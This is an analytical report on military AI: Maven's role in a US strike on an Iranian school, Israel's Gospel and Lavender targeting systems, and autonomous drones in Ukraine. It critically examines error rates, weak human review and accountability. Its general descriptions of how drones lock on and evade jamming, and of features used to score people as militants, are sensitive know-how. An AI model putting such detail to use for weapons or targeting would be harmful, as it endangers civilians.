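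Palantir says that it is not responsible for the data in Maven or for finding faults in the intelligence, and that nothing shows its software caused the mistake. The first claim is plausible, since the Defense Intelligence Agency maintains the target database. However, software can work as its maker intended and still mislead its users. Whether Maven misled its users depends largely on whether its screens showed the age of the school's record and on what Palantir taught users about checks the system did not make. Neither is publicly known.

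Besides failing to warn, Maven may have included the site among those it recommended for attack on the first day, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by EconoTimes. If so, the software repeated a false classification from the database as a recommendation, which a busy officer could mistake for new evidence. The New Indian Express stresses that the reporting does not show an AI system deciding on its own to attack a school. David Petraeus, a retired US general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final call, but that would not establish what the human had checked.

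Crootof (2026) argues in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* that the argument about AI is a distraction. She accepts that AI can spread the effects of bad data faster and lend them false confidence, but she holds that careful design can reduce most such risks and that the Pentagon had already started the necessary work. From 2022, it adopted a plan to reduce civilian harm, wrote a formal policy and hired about 166 people. Under Hegseth, it abandoned the policies and closed the offices.

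She argues for those offices partly on grounds of military effectiveness. A study of more than 2,000 incidents found that misidentification caused half of all cases of civilian harm in Afghanistan. Special operations missions also succeeded more often as their rate of civilian harm fell. A missile that hits a school instead of a base is wasted, so even an armed force that cared only about winning would have reason to check its targets.

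Crootof's argument fits the evidence well, because the Pentagon was responsible for preventing almost every known failure, including its staff's mistaken idea of what Maven did. Jack Shanahan, the founding director of Project Maven, similarly told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He said that targeting had declined as a career field over two decades, and that as early as 2017 he could barely find people for the work.

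Crootof gives the Hegseth cuts more weight than the timeline supports, though. The analyst's note went astray in 2019, three years before the programme Crootof defends began, and the programme had not fixed the no-strike list by 2024. A crew member on the Vincennes typed the label that misidentified the airliner as a fighter, but Crootof attributes it to the ship's Aegis system. Correcting this error, if anything, strengthens her case for blaming the process.

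In a September report, the UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, at Minab and in a strike on a sports complex in Lamerd. The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* reports that the mission considered the failure to update and confirm the intelligence "more than mere negligence". In the mission's view, the United States knew of a substantial risk that the building was civilian and acted recklessly.

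That finding is hard to reconcile with Bloomberg's account, in which reviewers were highly confident that the site was military, because people who are sure of something false are not aware of the risk. The finding is easier to defend if it concerns the organisation as a whole. Staff knew that the no-strike list was out of date, auditors had criticised the target database, and one analyst had correctly recorded what this building was. The leaked accounts cannot settle the legal question of whether knowledge scattered across an organisation can amount to recklessness. Crootof notes that the law sets a high bar for war crimes and leaves the victims of accidents without a remedy, and she wants a separate system to compensate them.

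The Straits Times also reports a claim by the mission, missing from the other accounts, that the United States relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. If that is true, staff had a recent reason to look closely at the building, and an old entry on an old list does not fully explain the strike. The two accounts could both be right if a tip about the commander led staff to give a long-listed site higher priority.

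The White House and the State Department rejected the mission's report. A White House spokesperson said that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict. Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026) reports that the same mission had found that Iran's government committed crimes against humanity against its own people.

The Pentagon's report could resolve several of these disputes. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* cites officials who say the inquiry has been nearly complete for several months, and sources who say Hegseth's advisers want to hold the report until after the elections. A Pentagon official said the investigation was still under way. A bill in the House of Representatives would require the Pentagon to give the report to a committee within 30 days of completion, so the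 deadline would not apply while the Pentagon describes the inquiry as unfinished. In 2021, the Pentagon took responsibility in less than a month for a drone strike that killed ten civilians in Kabul.

### Could AI have caught the error?

Albergotti argues that AI would probably not have made this mistake, because it can take in far more information than the people who maintain target lists. A closer look at satellite pictures or an internet search could have revealed the school, and Reuters found it in Iranian business listings. The analyst's 2019 note supports the claim that someone who looked could have noticed it. Repeatedly checking thousands of sites was the harder task, and software is well suited to that.

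One method is change detection, in which a program compares two pictures of the same place and marks the differences. The result depends on the date of the earlier picture. The program would mark the wall if it compared a picture from 2026 with one from 2012, but not with one from 2019, because the wall was already there by then. The earlier picture should therefore date from when someone last had good evidence of what the building was.

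Someone also has to ask for the comparison. Military experts told Albergotti that reviewers who notice an anomaly commonly send the target for closer analysis by computer vision. This can't catch an error that nobody suspects, and the reviewers at Minab reportedly suspected nothing. Running the comparison on every fixed target would remove that weakness.

Some targeting experts hope for an automated check that compares targets with public sources such as Google Maps and sends any mismatch to a person. Staff may have time for these reviews. In the invented example with 1,000 targets and 1,000 staff-hours, if the check flagged 200 targets, two-hour reviews would take 400 hours. If a looser threshold flagged 800, the reviews would take 1,600 hours, more than the staff have available.

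A public listing is evidence from outside the military's own files, which the reviewers at Minab lacked. It is not proof, because an enemy could invent a school on an online map to protect a base, and many real schools and clinics have no listing. A person should therefore check recent pictures when public listings conflict with the military's files. Agreement between the two should not count as clearance to strike.

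Finding the 2019 note might not have needed AI. If the analyst's tool and the target database had been linked, an ordinary search by coordinates could have shown the note beside the target. A language model could help where notes contain no coordinates or where spellings differ. English-language sources alone use the spellings Shajareh Tayyebeh, Shajarah Tayyebeh and Shajara Tayyiba for the school's name. But the model would need access to the database, and it would have to avoid matching the note to the wrong school, since AP reports that more than 30 schools in Iran have the same name.

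AI could probably have caught this error if someone had connected it to the right sources and set it to look for reasons not to attack. In the weeks before the war, CENTCOM had software that could quickly assemble a long list of targets, but apparently nothing comparable for removing targets from it. The task looks easier in hindsight because everyone now knows which of the 1,000 targets to examine.

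Palantir has since added a check of this kind. A source told Bloomberg that the company built tools to re-examine the intelligence behind a target, look for facts that would disqualify it, and flag inaccuracies "that human review may have missed". Neither Palantir nor the Pentagon has published how often the tools find a real error or raise a false alarm. The addition suggests that such a check was technically feasible, but it does not prove that Palantir had promised one earlier.

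If the function has access only to the target database, it is one more reviewer in the bottom row of the table and would have approved the school as a target. If it also has access to recent imagery, public maps and analysts' notes in other systems, it could provide the independent check that was missing.

It will also change how people work, because staff who wrongly believed that Maven looked for stale intelligence will now be partly right and may check even less. CENTCOM could measure this danger by planting old records in an exercise, each for a building that has since become a school or clinic, and counting how many the tool flags and how many of the rest its staff find. Staff would then know how far to rely on the tool when it does not flag a target.

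## Israel's border sensors and target lists

In the Minab case, some American staff reportedly took the absence of a software warning to mean that a record was current. The Israeli army made a similar mistake before 7 October 2023, when it took a quiet border with Gaza to mean that its barrier was working. In the war that followed, according to Israeli intelligence officers, the army made the opposite mistake and acted on a machine's output with hardly any checking. The border failure is well documented and can be explained without AI. The army denies most of the claims about target lists, which concern AI directly.

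### The Gaza barrier

Fighters led by Hamas, the armed group that governed Gaza, broke through a $1.1 billion high-tech barrier. They killed 1,200 people and took 251 hostage, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *How Israel failed to anticipate Hamas*.

Cameras, radar and motion sensors along the barrier sent pictures and alarms to operations rooms, where soldiers monitored them and could remotely fire machine guns mounted on towers. According to press accounts from the first weeks of the war, the attackers disabled this equipment. Under cover of rocket fire, small drones dropped explosives on observation towers, the guns and the phone masts that carried their signals. Snipers shot out cameras, and gunmen opened the fence with explosives and bulldozers.

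A remote-controlled gun is useless if its operator can't see through the camera or send a command. An attacker who cuts the link can disable many guns at once, however well each one works. Soldiers at the fence can still see and shoot when a phone mast is knocked out, although a large enough force can overwhelm them.

None of this equipment needed AI to work. The guns fire when a soldier presses a button, and a simple motion sensor raises an alarm when a signal exceeds a fixed level. Nadibaidze and colleagues class systems that follow a programmed sequence as traditional automation, not AI. A model that recognised people in the camera footage would have been little help once the footage stopped.

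In early 2025 the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) and the Shin Bet, the internal security service, published findings from their own inquiries. The IDF concluded that it had "failed in its mission to protect Israeli civilians", according to the BBC's *Israel's military failed to protect civilians, first report on 7 October attack*. The Christian Science Monitor reports that both organisations said they had relied on technology at the expense of human intelligence, meaning informants and others who might have learned what Hamas intended.

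The barrier also created a false sense of security that led the army to station fewer troops along the border, according to Ynet, an Israeli news site. *Major internal investigation reveals IDF failures in October 7 attack* (Bunkall, 2025) reports that the army kept only the minimum force for everyday threats there because it was concentrating on Iran and the Lebanese group Hezbollah. The Shin Bet found that Israel had thought the barrier more fortified than it was (Michigan Public, 2025).

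Cutting troops can cancel the benefit of a good barrier. Suppose a fence delays intruders for ten minutes after the alarm and the nearest patrol is six minutes away, so the patrol arrives four minutes before they get through. If the army removes half the patrols and the nearest is now twelve minutes away, the intruders get through two minutes before it arrives, even if every sensor works.

The barrier did help. According to Ynet, it forced Hamas to find ways to invade without using tunnels. But success against tunnels, or against a few intruders at a time, does not show whether the barrier could stop an assault at many points at once.

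Technology was one cause among several, and the published findings don't show how much each contributed. The Center for Israel Education (2025) lists overreliance on technological surveillance as one of six findings, alongside missed warning signs and a failure to review assumptions critically. Israel365 News reports that the army detected someone activating Israeli SIM cards inside Gaza the evening before the attack, but nobody raised an alert. According to the news agency JNS, the chief of staff, Herzi Halevi, did not hear of "Jericho Wall", the Israeli name for a Hamas invasion plan, until two weeks into the war. In both cases the army had the information but people did not act on it or pass it on, much as the Minab analyst's note never reached the target database.

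These failures made it riskier to keep so few troops at the border. Israel365 News reports that the army had relied too much on getting an early warning in time to prepare its defences. Commanders who expect such a warning can reasonably keep a small force at the fence. If the warning doesn't come, that force has to hold the border alone, and on 7 October the attackers greatly outnumbered it. FDD (2025), a briefing from an American think tank, notes that the army learned only later that its Gaza Division had been "defeated" for several hours.

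### Gospel and the supply of targets

In the bombing campaign that followed, the army used software to help find targets, including a system called Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) that recommends buildings to attack. +972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’*, an investigation from November 2023, draws on interviews with seven current and former members of Israel's intelligence community. They said that Gospel relies largely on AI and processes more data than tens of thousands of officers could. Its recommendations include the homes of suspected members of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group. One former officer said that a person looks at each target before an attack but "need not spend a lot of time" on it. The interviews don't explain how the software scores a building.

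The army says Gospel helps it do great damage to the enemy with minimal harm to non-combatants. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said it raised the number of new targets from 50 a year to 100 a day. The two figures can't cover the same kind of work, because Israel struck at least 5,266 targets in Gaza in 2014 alone, which would have taken more than a century to find at 50 a year. He may have meant new targets found in peacetime, or only one type of target. Software was also not the only change, because in 2019 the army had set up a unit of several hundred people to produce targets with AI.

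+972 Magazine's strike counts allow a rough test of how the software affected the pace of bombing. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Israeli operation in Gaza | Targets attacked | Days | Targets per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 3,400 | 22 | 155 |
| 2012 | about 1,500 | 8 | 188 |
| 2014 | 5,266 to 6,231 | 51 | 103 to 122 |
| 2021 | 1,500 | 11 | 136 |
| 2023, up to 10 November | 15,000 | 35 | 429 |

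Kochavi said that the target machine was already running in 2021, yet Israel struck 136 targets a day in that year's operation, within the range of earlier operations. The pace tripled only in 2023, after the attack of 7 October and after Israel deliberately loosened its rules on what to bomb. In the first five days of that bombing, half of the targets were what the army called "power targets", such as residential towers and public buildings. Officers told the magazine that the army bombed these to put pressure on civilians.

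However, the same officers said that the air force ran out of targets with military value after three weeks in 2014 and after ten days in 2021. A faster supply of targets probably made the higher pace easier to sustain, though it may not have caused it.

*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) argues that the deeper danger of such systems is that they can increase destruction without any formal breach of the law. The law of war permits attacks on enemy forces but does not require an army to attack every lawful target. In the past, armies left many targets alone partly because they could not find them all. Software that finds more of them removes that limit. Shereshevsky presents the argument as theoretical and leaves open whether an army in a bitter urban war would have destroyed much less without the software.

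Pressure to produce targets also affected how carefully people worked. One member of the new unit said superiors judged staff by how many targets they generated, and there was no time to study each in depth. Such pressure gives staff a reason to skip checks whether or not they trust the software.

### How Lavender reportedly works

Lavender rates people instead of buildings. +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024) relies on six Israeli intelligence officers who served in the war and were directly involved with AI-generated targets. They said Lavender analyses surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents and gives almost everyone a rating from 1 to 100 for how likely they are to be active in the military wing of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. Developers trained the software on data about known operatives, and it searches the rest of the population for the same features.

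A book by the commander of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, gives examples of useful features for a machine like Lavender. They include belonging to a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and moving house often. The book does not name Lavender, so Lavender may not use these features.

People who scored above a threshold became potential targets, and the threshold varied. An officer whom the magazine calls B. said that superiors shouted at his team for more targets, and that on days when there were too few, the army attacked people with lower scores. He said the system marked 37,000 people at its peak. Lavender marked many police officers and civil defence workers when the definition of a Hamas operative was broadest.

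At first, the army used Lavender only as an aid. About two weeks into the war, staff checked several hundred of its names by hand and found that 90% were affiliated with Hamas. The army then approved its general use. After that, the officers said, they had to treat a name from Lavender much like an order, and nobody required them to examine the intelligence behind it. B. spent about 20 seconds on each name, checking that the target was a man, because the armed groups have no women in their military wings.

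Other software, including a program called "Where's Daddy?", tracked the people Lavender had marked and alerted an officer when they entered their family homes. One officer recalled adding about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen.

Four of the six officers gave the figure of 37,000, but the 20-second review comes from B. alone. The officers also differ on timing. An officer called E. said that mass bombing of junior members lasted only a week or two, which would put most of it before the army approved Lavender for general use. Another said that tens of thousands of names went into the tracking software some weeks later. The figure of 37,000 counts the people Lavender marked, not those the army attacked, and no count of the latter is public. Fortune (2024) and Ynet also reported the claims, but both relayed the same officers'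 accounts and so do not independently confirm them.

The IDF rejects this account. It told the Guardian that Lavender is "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, and denied using AI to identify terrorists or predict who is one. It also said that its directives require analysts to verify each target independently.

Officers' conduct in the first weeks of a war can differ from what the directives require, so that part of the denial does not contradict their accounts. The denial of prediction is harder to accept because, in a 2023 lecture, the head of Unit 8200's AI centre described a system that finds "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants. He said his staff ranked the results and set a threshold, and that the system had helped identify commanders of Hamas missile squads in 2021. He also stressed that people make the final decisions.

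Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools the Israeli military uses in Gaza rely on faulty data and inexact approximations. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, judges that the military has used AI more for speed than for accuracy, but adds that nobody can fully assess the claims without access to the systems.

### Ten per cent of 37,000

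If 10% of the 37,000 names were wrong, 3,700 people on the list did not belong there. That rate came from a small sample, so it could be off by chance. If staff checked 300 names, the true error rate could plausibly be between 6.6% and 13.4%, or roughly 2,400 to 5,000 people.

Wrongly marking 3,700 of Gaza's 2.3 million residents, or about one non-member in 600, would be a strong result for a classifier. Because fighters are a small share of the population, a system that wrongly marked one non-member in 100 would have put more than 22,000 wrong names on the list.

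The true share of wrong names was probably higher than 10%, because the army kept moving the threshold. In an invented example, a check correctly finds that 10% of the names on a list of 20,000 are wrong. Lowering the threshold adds 17,000 people with weaker scores, 30% of whom are wrongly listed. The full list of 37,000 then contains 7,100 wrong names, or 19%.

The length of the list is another reason to doubt its accuracy. According to +972 Magazine, Israel estimated that Hamas had about 30,000 members in Gaza. If that was right, a list of 37,000 had to include at least 7,000 people who were not in Hamas. Some of them would have been members of Islamic Jihad, whom Lavender was also used to identify, but the published accounts don't give a number.

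The check may also have measured the wrong thing. Staff looked for affiliation with Hamas, which ran Gaza's government as well as an armed force. A source who worked with the team that trained Lavender said the training data included employees of the Internal Security Ministry and civil defence workers. If the staff who checked the sample used an equally loose definition, they would have counted a civil defence worker as a correct result. The 90% would then show how often Lavender's results matched that definition, not how often it identified fighters.

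To verify any of this, an outsider would need the names, their scores, the threshold on each day and the evidence about each person. The army has published none of these. Death tolls can't replace this information, because the Gaza Health Ministry does not record which of the dead belonged to armed groups.

### The deaths that commanders accepted

Wrong names on the target lists explain only a small part of the civilian deaths the officers describe. Two of them said that in the first weeks the army allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior operative. B. said the limit later dropped to five and then rose again. The IDF says it weighs the expected civilian harm of each strike individually and does not attack when that harm would be excessive.

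The table compares the effects of wrong names and the number of bystanders. An officer called A. gave the example of one Hamas member at home with ten civilians. The table assumes 100 strikes on such houses, each killing everyone inside.

| Invented example | Fighters killed | Civilians killed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of names wrong, ten other people in each house | 90 | 1,010 |
| No strikes on wrong names, ten other people in each house | 90 | 900 |
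| 10% of names wrong, two other people in each house | 90 | 210 |

Removing every wrong name would save 110 civilians, while attacking the same men when only two other people were nearby would save 800. In practice, a strict limit would also let some fighters escape. B. complained that the limit of five made attacks very difficult, because the army could not bomb a house when the whole family was at home. Even with a more accurate classifier, a commander would have to weigh the civilians saved against the fighters who escape.

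Other choices also increased the number of deaths. The officers said the army attacked people at home because they were easier to find there, and used unguided bombs on junior targets to save expensive ones. The IDF replies that most of its munitions are precision-guided and that trained pilots can also drop unguided bombs accurately. *Why human agency is still central to Israel's AI-powered warfare* (Goodfriend, 2024) places responsibility on senior commanders and technology companies. The officers' testimony supports the charge against commanders, since people chose the threshold, the casualty limit and the length of the review.

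Software made those choices matter more by lengthening the target list. At one strike per name and ten civilian deaths per strike, a list of 100 names leads to 1,000 civilian deaths, and a list of 1,000 leads to 10,000. Officers said that by April 2024 the army had stopped generating junior targets in large numbers, partly because of American pressure.

### A score without its grounds

Suppose a reviewer opens a file that contains a name, a phone number and a score of 83. The score might come from an intercepted order to fire rockets, which would be strong evidence. It might also come from a second-hand phone that once belonged to a fighter, in which case the reviewer should find out who was using the phone and when. Or it might come from a family chat group that includes a cousin in Hamas, in which case the reviewer should find out who else belongs to the group. A reviewer who sees only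 the score doesn't know which of these checks to make, or whether an informant's report that seems to confirm the score was used to calculate it.

Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, distinguish two kinds of opacity. A system is opaque in practice when people could understand it but lack the skill or time. It is opaque in principle when nobody could fully understand it, for example because a model has learned links between features that have no clear meaning to a person. Wood and Rebera expect both kinds in almost any system trained on large amounts of data.

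Lavender's reported opacity was partly procedural. The officers said that nobody required them to look at the raw intelligence, which the army had already collected. Commanders could have fixed this by ordering staff to read it, without changing the model.

A list of the features that raised the score would also help, because the reviewer could check whether each one was true. But even a true feature can mislead: if frequent moves raise a person's score, that feature loses its value in a war that displaced 1.7 million of Gaza's people within weeks. The list would also not show that the developers had counted civil defence workers as operatives, unless it included a description of the training data.

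Reviewers can sometimes catch a system's mistakes without understanding how it works. In an example from Wood and Rebera, software flags an unarmed person as a threat, and a human operator watching the video sees no weapon and stops the process. Membership of an armed group usually isn't visible in the way a weapon is, so a reviewer checking for it needs intelligence from a source that the model did not use.

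The only check that Lavender's users describe was listening for a male voice, which was poorly suited to catching the system's errors. B. said that most mistakes happened when a target had given his phone to his son, his older brother or another man. The check would catch a phone that the target's wife was using, but it would miss one that his brother was using.

A reviewer who has no way to find errors will rarely find any, and will come to see the review as pointless. B. said that he had "zero added value as a human" apart from giving approval. At 20 seconds each, 37,000 names take about 206 hours to review. A proper check of half an hour each would take 18,500 hours, or about 23 eight-hour days for 100 analysts. That is a long time in the first weeks of a war, but possible for an army with several hundred people working on targets.

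Automation bias may not explain this. Although experiments have shown that people can give up a right answer on a machine's advice, a recent one that Shereshevsky conducted with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross found no automation bias in decisions about strikes. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from a decision-support system, especially if many civilians would die. The gap disappeared when participants received more detailed information. Shereshevsky cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations.

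The experiment does not contradict the officers' account of Lavender. They said that the army had told them to accept the names Lavender produced, and did not claim that they found its output convincing. If so, training individual officers to be more sceptical would have achieved little while the order was in force.

### Human judgment and outcome tests

Human judgment can be opaque as well. An experienced officer may feel that a target is wrong and be unable to say why. B. went further in defending Lavender. He said that everyone in his unit had lost people on 7 October, and that he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier.

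Wood and Rebera value expert intuition because nobody can reduce it to rules. They argue that a skilled operator can learn when to rely on an opaque system, as a handler does with an animal. But a handler sees when the animal is right or wrong, while an officer who never finds out whether the man in a bombed house was a fighter cannot learn when to rely on the system's score.

A commander can question an officer and hold them responsible, but cannot do the same with a model. Different officers also tend to make different mistakes, while a model that misreads second-hand phones will misread every one in Gaza. But a model does not grieve or get tired, and researchers can measure its errors by running it on thousands of past cases, which would be hard to do with a person.

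For these reasons Wood and Rebera do not reject opaque systems. By default they would not use one unless it clearly improves the result, and they allow it when commanders would otherwise be too overloaded to judge well. Lavender's defenders could appeal to that exception. One officer said that in war there is no time to build a case against every target. But the overload in Gaza came from the army's decision after 7 October to target all operatives, regardless of rank. In earlier wars it had applied its full checks to a few dozen senior operatives, and it could have kept more of those checks by targeting fewer people.

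Testing scores against outcomes is in principle a good answer to opacity, because nobody has to understand the model. A forecaster who gives an 80% chance of rain earns trust if it rains on about 80% of those days. Testers could likewise take people whom Lavender had rated around 80, find out what share were fighters, and repeat this for other scores. They would also have to sample people below the threshold to learn how many fighters the system missed.

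Establishing who was a fighter is the hard part. The testers would need a written definition that separates fighters from civilian employees of Hamas, and evidence that the model had not used, such as captured membership records. They should classify each person without seeing the scores. Deaths in air strikes are poor evidence, because if staff record every man killed in a marked house as a fighter, the score will always appear correct.

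The testers would have to repeat the work whenever the threshold or conditions changed. They would need about 700 names from each period to reliably tell a 10% error rate from a 15% one. The reported check took place once, before the army approved the system for general use. It covered several hundred names and apparently included only people Lavender had selected.

Even a good test would show only what share of the names were wrong, not which ones. One officer told +972 Magazine that the army treated mistakes "statistically", so staff could go ahead without being sure about a particular person. Critics object that a known error rate is not a reason to believe that any one man is a fighter. A defender can answer that human analysts have an error rate too, even if nobody has measured it.

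To settle that part of the dispute, the army would have to give the same files to analysts working without Lavender and compare their errors with the system's. It would also need to record how long each analyst took, because a 20-second review and a full investigation are very different standards to compare Lavender against.

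## AI-guided drones in Ukraine

Hamas disabled Israel's remote-controlled guns partly by destroying the phone masts that carried their signals. Attack drones in Ukraine also depend on signals that an enemy can disrupt. Most are first-person-view (FPV) drones, whose pilot watches video from the drone's camera and steers by radio. A jammer transmits noise on the frequencies the drone uses. If the noise drowns out the video, the pilot cannot see, and if it drowns out the commands, the drone stops responding.

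Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator who is now an analyst in a Ukrainian drone regiment, said that pilots often lose the link to their drone shortly before impact, according to El HuffPost's *Ucrania combate con drones que siguen solos hasta el objetivo*. Even without jamming, a drone connected through the satellite service Starlink can lose its signal in a steep dive because its antenna no longer points at the satellites. Engineers on both sides have responded with terminal guidance, onboard software that steers the drone over the last stretch.

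### From lock to impact

NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a test outside Kyiv of a small first-person-view (FPV) drone with an added camera and computer, made by the Ukrainian firm The Fourth Law. A pilot flew the drone by hand and selected a target, an old car that an employee was driving along a dirt road. When a red flash on the monitor showed that the software had locked on, the pilot let go of the control stick and the drone flew itself to the car. On this model, the computer takes over for the last 500 metres.

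The software holds a lock on a target by finding the patch of each new camera frame that best matches it, measuring how far that patch has drifted, and adjusting the motors to correct the course. This process needs neither a radio link nor GPS, so jamming them does not interrupt it. Oleksii Hetman, a military analyst quoted in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication*, said that such a system compares images with stored examples and does not "understand" the situation as an operator does.

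VTC News' *Ukraine nâng cấp UAV AI, tự khoá mục tiêu* recounts a strike near the village of Borysivka, where a Russian drone crew seemed to be hiding in abandoned warehouses. Two pilots had failed to hit the site because jamming brought down their ordinary drones. A third, called Lipa, flew a Bumblebee, a drone with terminal guidance. His navigator confirmed the building by comparing the camera picture with a digital map, and Lipa locked on and flipped a switch. The Bumblebee lost its link near the ground but still hit the outer wall. Another drone filmed the explosion, but it was unclear whether any Russian soldiers were hurt.

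The distance at which software can lock on to a target has grown from 300 metres to an average of 1 km in combat, and up to 2 km in the best conditions, according to *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by the American think tank CSIS. A longer lock distance lets a drone get past jammers with a longer range, but it also lengthens the time in which nobody may be able to call off the attack. The table assumes a drone that flies at 100 km per hour and loses its link as soon as it locks on.

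| Lock distance | Time without human control | How far a person could walk in that time |
|---|---|---|
| 300 metres | 11 seconds | 15 metres |
| 500 metres | 18 seconds | 25 metres |
| 1 km | 36 seconds | 50 metres |
| 2 km | 72 seconds | 100 metres |

If a drone locks onto its target from 2 km away, someone who was 100 metres from the target when the pilot last saw the video feed could be standing next to it at impact.

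### Drones that choose their own target

Terminal guidance leaves the choice of target to the pilot. Some newer drones fly to a preprogrammed area, where software chooses the target. On 6 July 2026, a Russian Molniya drone, apparently working this way, exploded beside a petrol station in the city of Zaporizhzhia, killing a 19-year-old student and two men.

Meduza's *NYT* (2026) reports the evidence the New York Times gathered from Ukrainian officials, drone experts and investigators. The drone flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. Molniya drones that struck the city had cameras but no antennas for contacting an operator, and they carried a small Nvidia computer. Its contents were unencrypted, and experts found terrain images for navigation and code that, they said, showed which kinds of target the drone had been trained to recognise. They believe that operators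 sent the drone to the petrol station and that the software then chose a target there, probably propane tanks.

The missing antenna alone does not prove this. Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* points out that a drone on a pre-programmed route needs no antenna either. The code is much stronger evidence, but the accounts rely on Ukrainian specialists' descriptions of it. Reporters photographed the computers in two other drones, and the article does not show the wreckage of the one that killed the three civilians. Kateryna Bondar, a CSIS analyst, said that if the findings hold, these are the first documented civilian deaths from a Russian drone with such a system.

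Bondar told Nover in March 2025 that "killer robots" were not yet on the battlefield in Ukraine (*In Ukraine's AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots*). A Ukrainian drone maker has since claimed otherwise. HuffPost Greece's *Εξολοθρευτές στο μέτωπο* relays a New Scientist report from June 2026 in which Alexander Kokhanovsky described a one-off test two years earlier. He said ten drones flew 3 to 5 km towards the front, switched to a "Terminator" mode and attacked whatever their model found. Crews then flew piloted drones over the area and concluded that the ten had hit a couple of soldiers and a truck. Kokhanovsky did not oversee the test, and no video of the strikes exists.

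### How much guidance improves the hit rate

CSIS reported in March 2025 that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that successfully engage their target from around 10–20% to around 70–80%. CSIS describes this as three to four times the chance of success, which is right if the starting rate was 20%, but from 10% the increase would be seven- or eightfold. The study also found that one or two drones could often do what had taken eight or nine, which implies a starting rate of about 12%.

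The evidence behind these rates is weak. The study draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers, who benefit from a high figure. Its summary does not give the number of flights, the dates or a breakdown by type of target. Ukrainian forces also expected these drones to land within a "reasonable radius" of the target, not on a precise point, so some successes may not be direct hits.

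The measured hit rate depends heavily on which flights count. In a hypothetical example, crews launch 100 guided drones. Forty crash or lose their way before they are close enough to lock on, and 45 of the other 60 hit. The hit rate is then 75% of the drones that locked on but only 45% of those launched. If 15 of 100 piloted drones hit, guidance would triple the hits per launch, but counting only the drones that locked on would make the gain look fivefold. Guidance also adds less where there is little jamming, because pilots hit more often by hand there, so one pair of rates cannot describe the whole front.

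There is still good reason to expect a large gain, because jamming often breaks the link between pilot and drone, and terminal guidance can work without it. The largest claims need more caution. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, who runs The Fourth Law, told NPR that AI "can make you 10,000 times more effective". Higher hit rates cannot explain that figure, because a drone that already hits 10% of the time can improve its hit rate at most tenfold.

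### Both sides in late 2026

Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, when it built nearly 2 million drones of all kinds. Breaking Defense (2025) reported Bondar's estimate that the military wanted AI guidance on at least half of the drones it bought in 2025, or about a million. It is unclear whether Ukraine reached that goal. In August 2026 Zhluktenko said that many Ukrainian drones had target lock, and by October dozens of units were using The Fourth Law's drone. But VTC News reported that fully piloted drones were still the majority in the 2025 fighting and caused most of the casualties.

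Ukraine is also testing drones that select targets independently. Mykhailo Fedorov, a former defence minister, said its forces were testing them in Russian-annexed Crimea. Meduza adds that no one has reported deaths from the drones' attacks there.

Ukrainian officials say Russia tested autonomous drones at Zaporizhzhia in May 2026. *Росія масово використовує автономні дрони "Молния" зі штучним інтелектом у Запоріжжі* (Костенко, 2026) reports that on 3 July, three days before the deaths at the petrol station, a Ukrainian electronic warfare expert known as Flash said Russia had begun using them there on a mass scale. The hardware is not a major obstacle. Ruberry (2026), in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, notes that Nvidia's minicomputer is not on sale in Russia but is available from resellers, and it costs only a few hundred dollars. International Business Times' *Russian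 Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians* describes two other Russian models with the same type of computer. One of them, the V2U, navigates without GPS by comparing camera images with stored pictures of the terrain.

Russia also flies some of its long-range Shahed attack drones by remote control. Safronov (2026) reports in *Anti-MESH Dome Deployed in Kyiv to Disrupt Shahed Communications* that Ukraine has set up a large system in Kyiv to jam them. If the jamming works, Russia will have another reason to replace remote control with software.

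Ukraine's interceptor drones chase Russian Shahed drones in the air. In the most automated design, the operator selects a target on a screen and orders the attack, and the interceptor then calculates its course and locks on, according to Gândul's *Ucraina pregătește introducerea dronelor interceptoare autonome împotriva Shahed-urilor rusești*. The Ukrainian defence ministry says that about 95% of the process is automated. That figure measures the operator's workload, not the share of interceptions that succeed.

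UNIAN's *Дрони почнуть боротися з дронами* describes a demonstration of another interceptor, the P1-Sun, in which the software spotted a replica Shahed long before the pilot did. The maker, SkyFall, says it can build 50,000 interceptors a month, but trained operators are scarce. Automation could ease that shortage, though few interceptions have used it so far. Varenikova's *Ucrania usa la IA para derribar drones de Rusia* reports that in June 2026 SkyFall counted dozens of AI-assisted strikes since November among thousands of interceptions, which would be a few per cent at most.

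Faster targets strengthen the case for AI guidance. Jet-powered Russian drones can cut the time mobile gun crews have to react from about a minute to as little as six seconds (Katola, 2026, *Ukraine's new interceptor drone moves toward mass production after first kills*). A third of the jet-powered Shaheds evaded interception in October (Katola, 2026, *Ground robot joins Ukraine's hunt for Russia's jet Shaheds*). The interception rate was improving late that month, but Euronews warned in *Ukraine improves drone interception rates despite Starlink disruptions* (2026) that satellite link failures threatened the progress. These figures do not separate AI-guided interceptors from other defences, so they do not show how much the software contributed.

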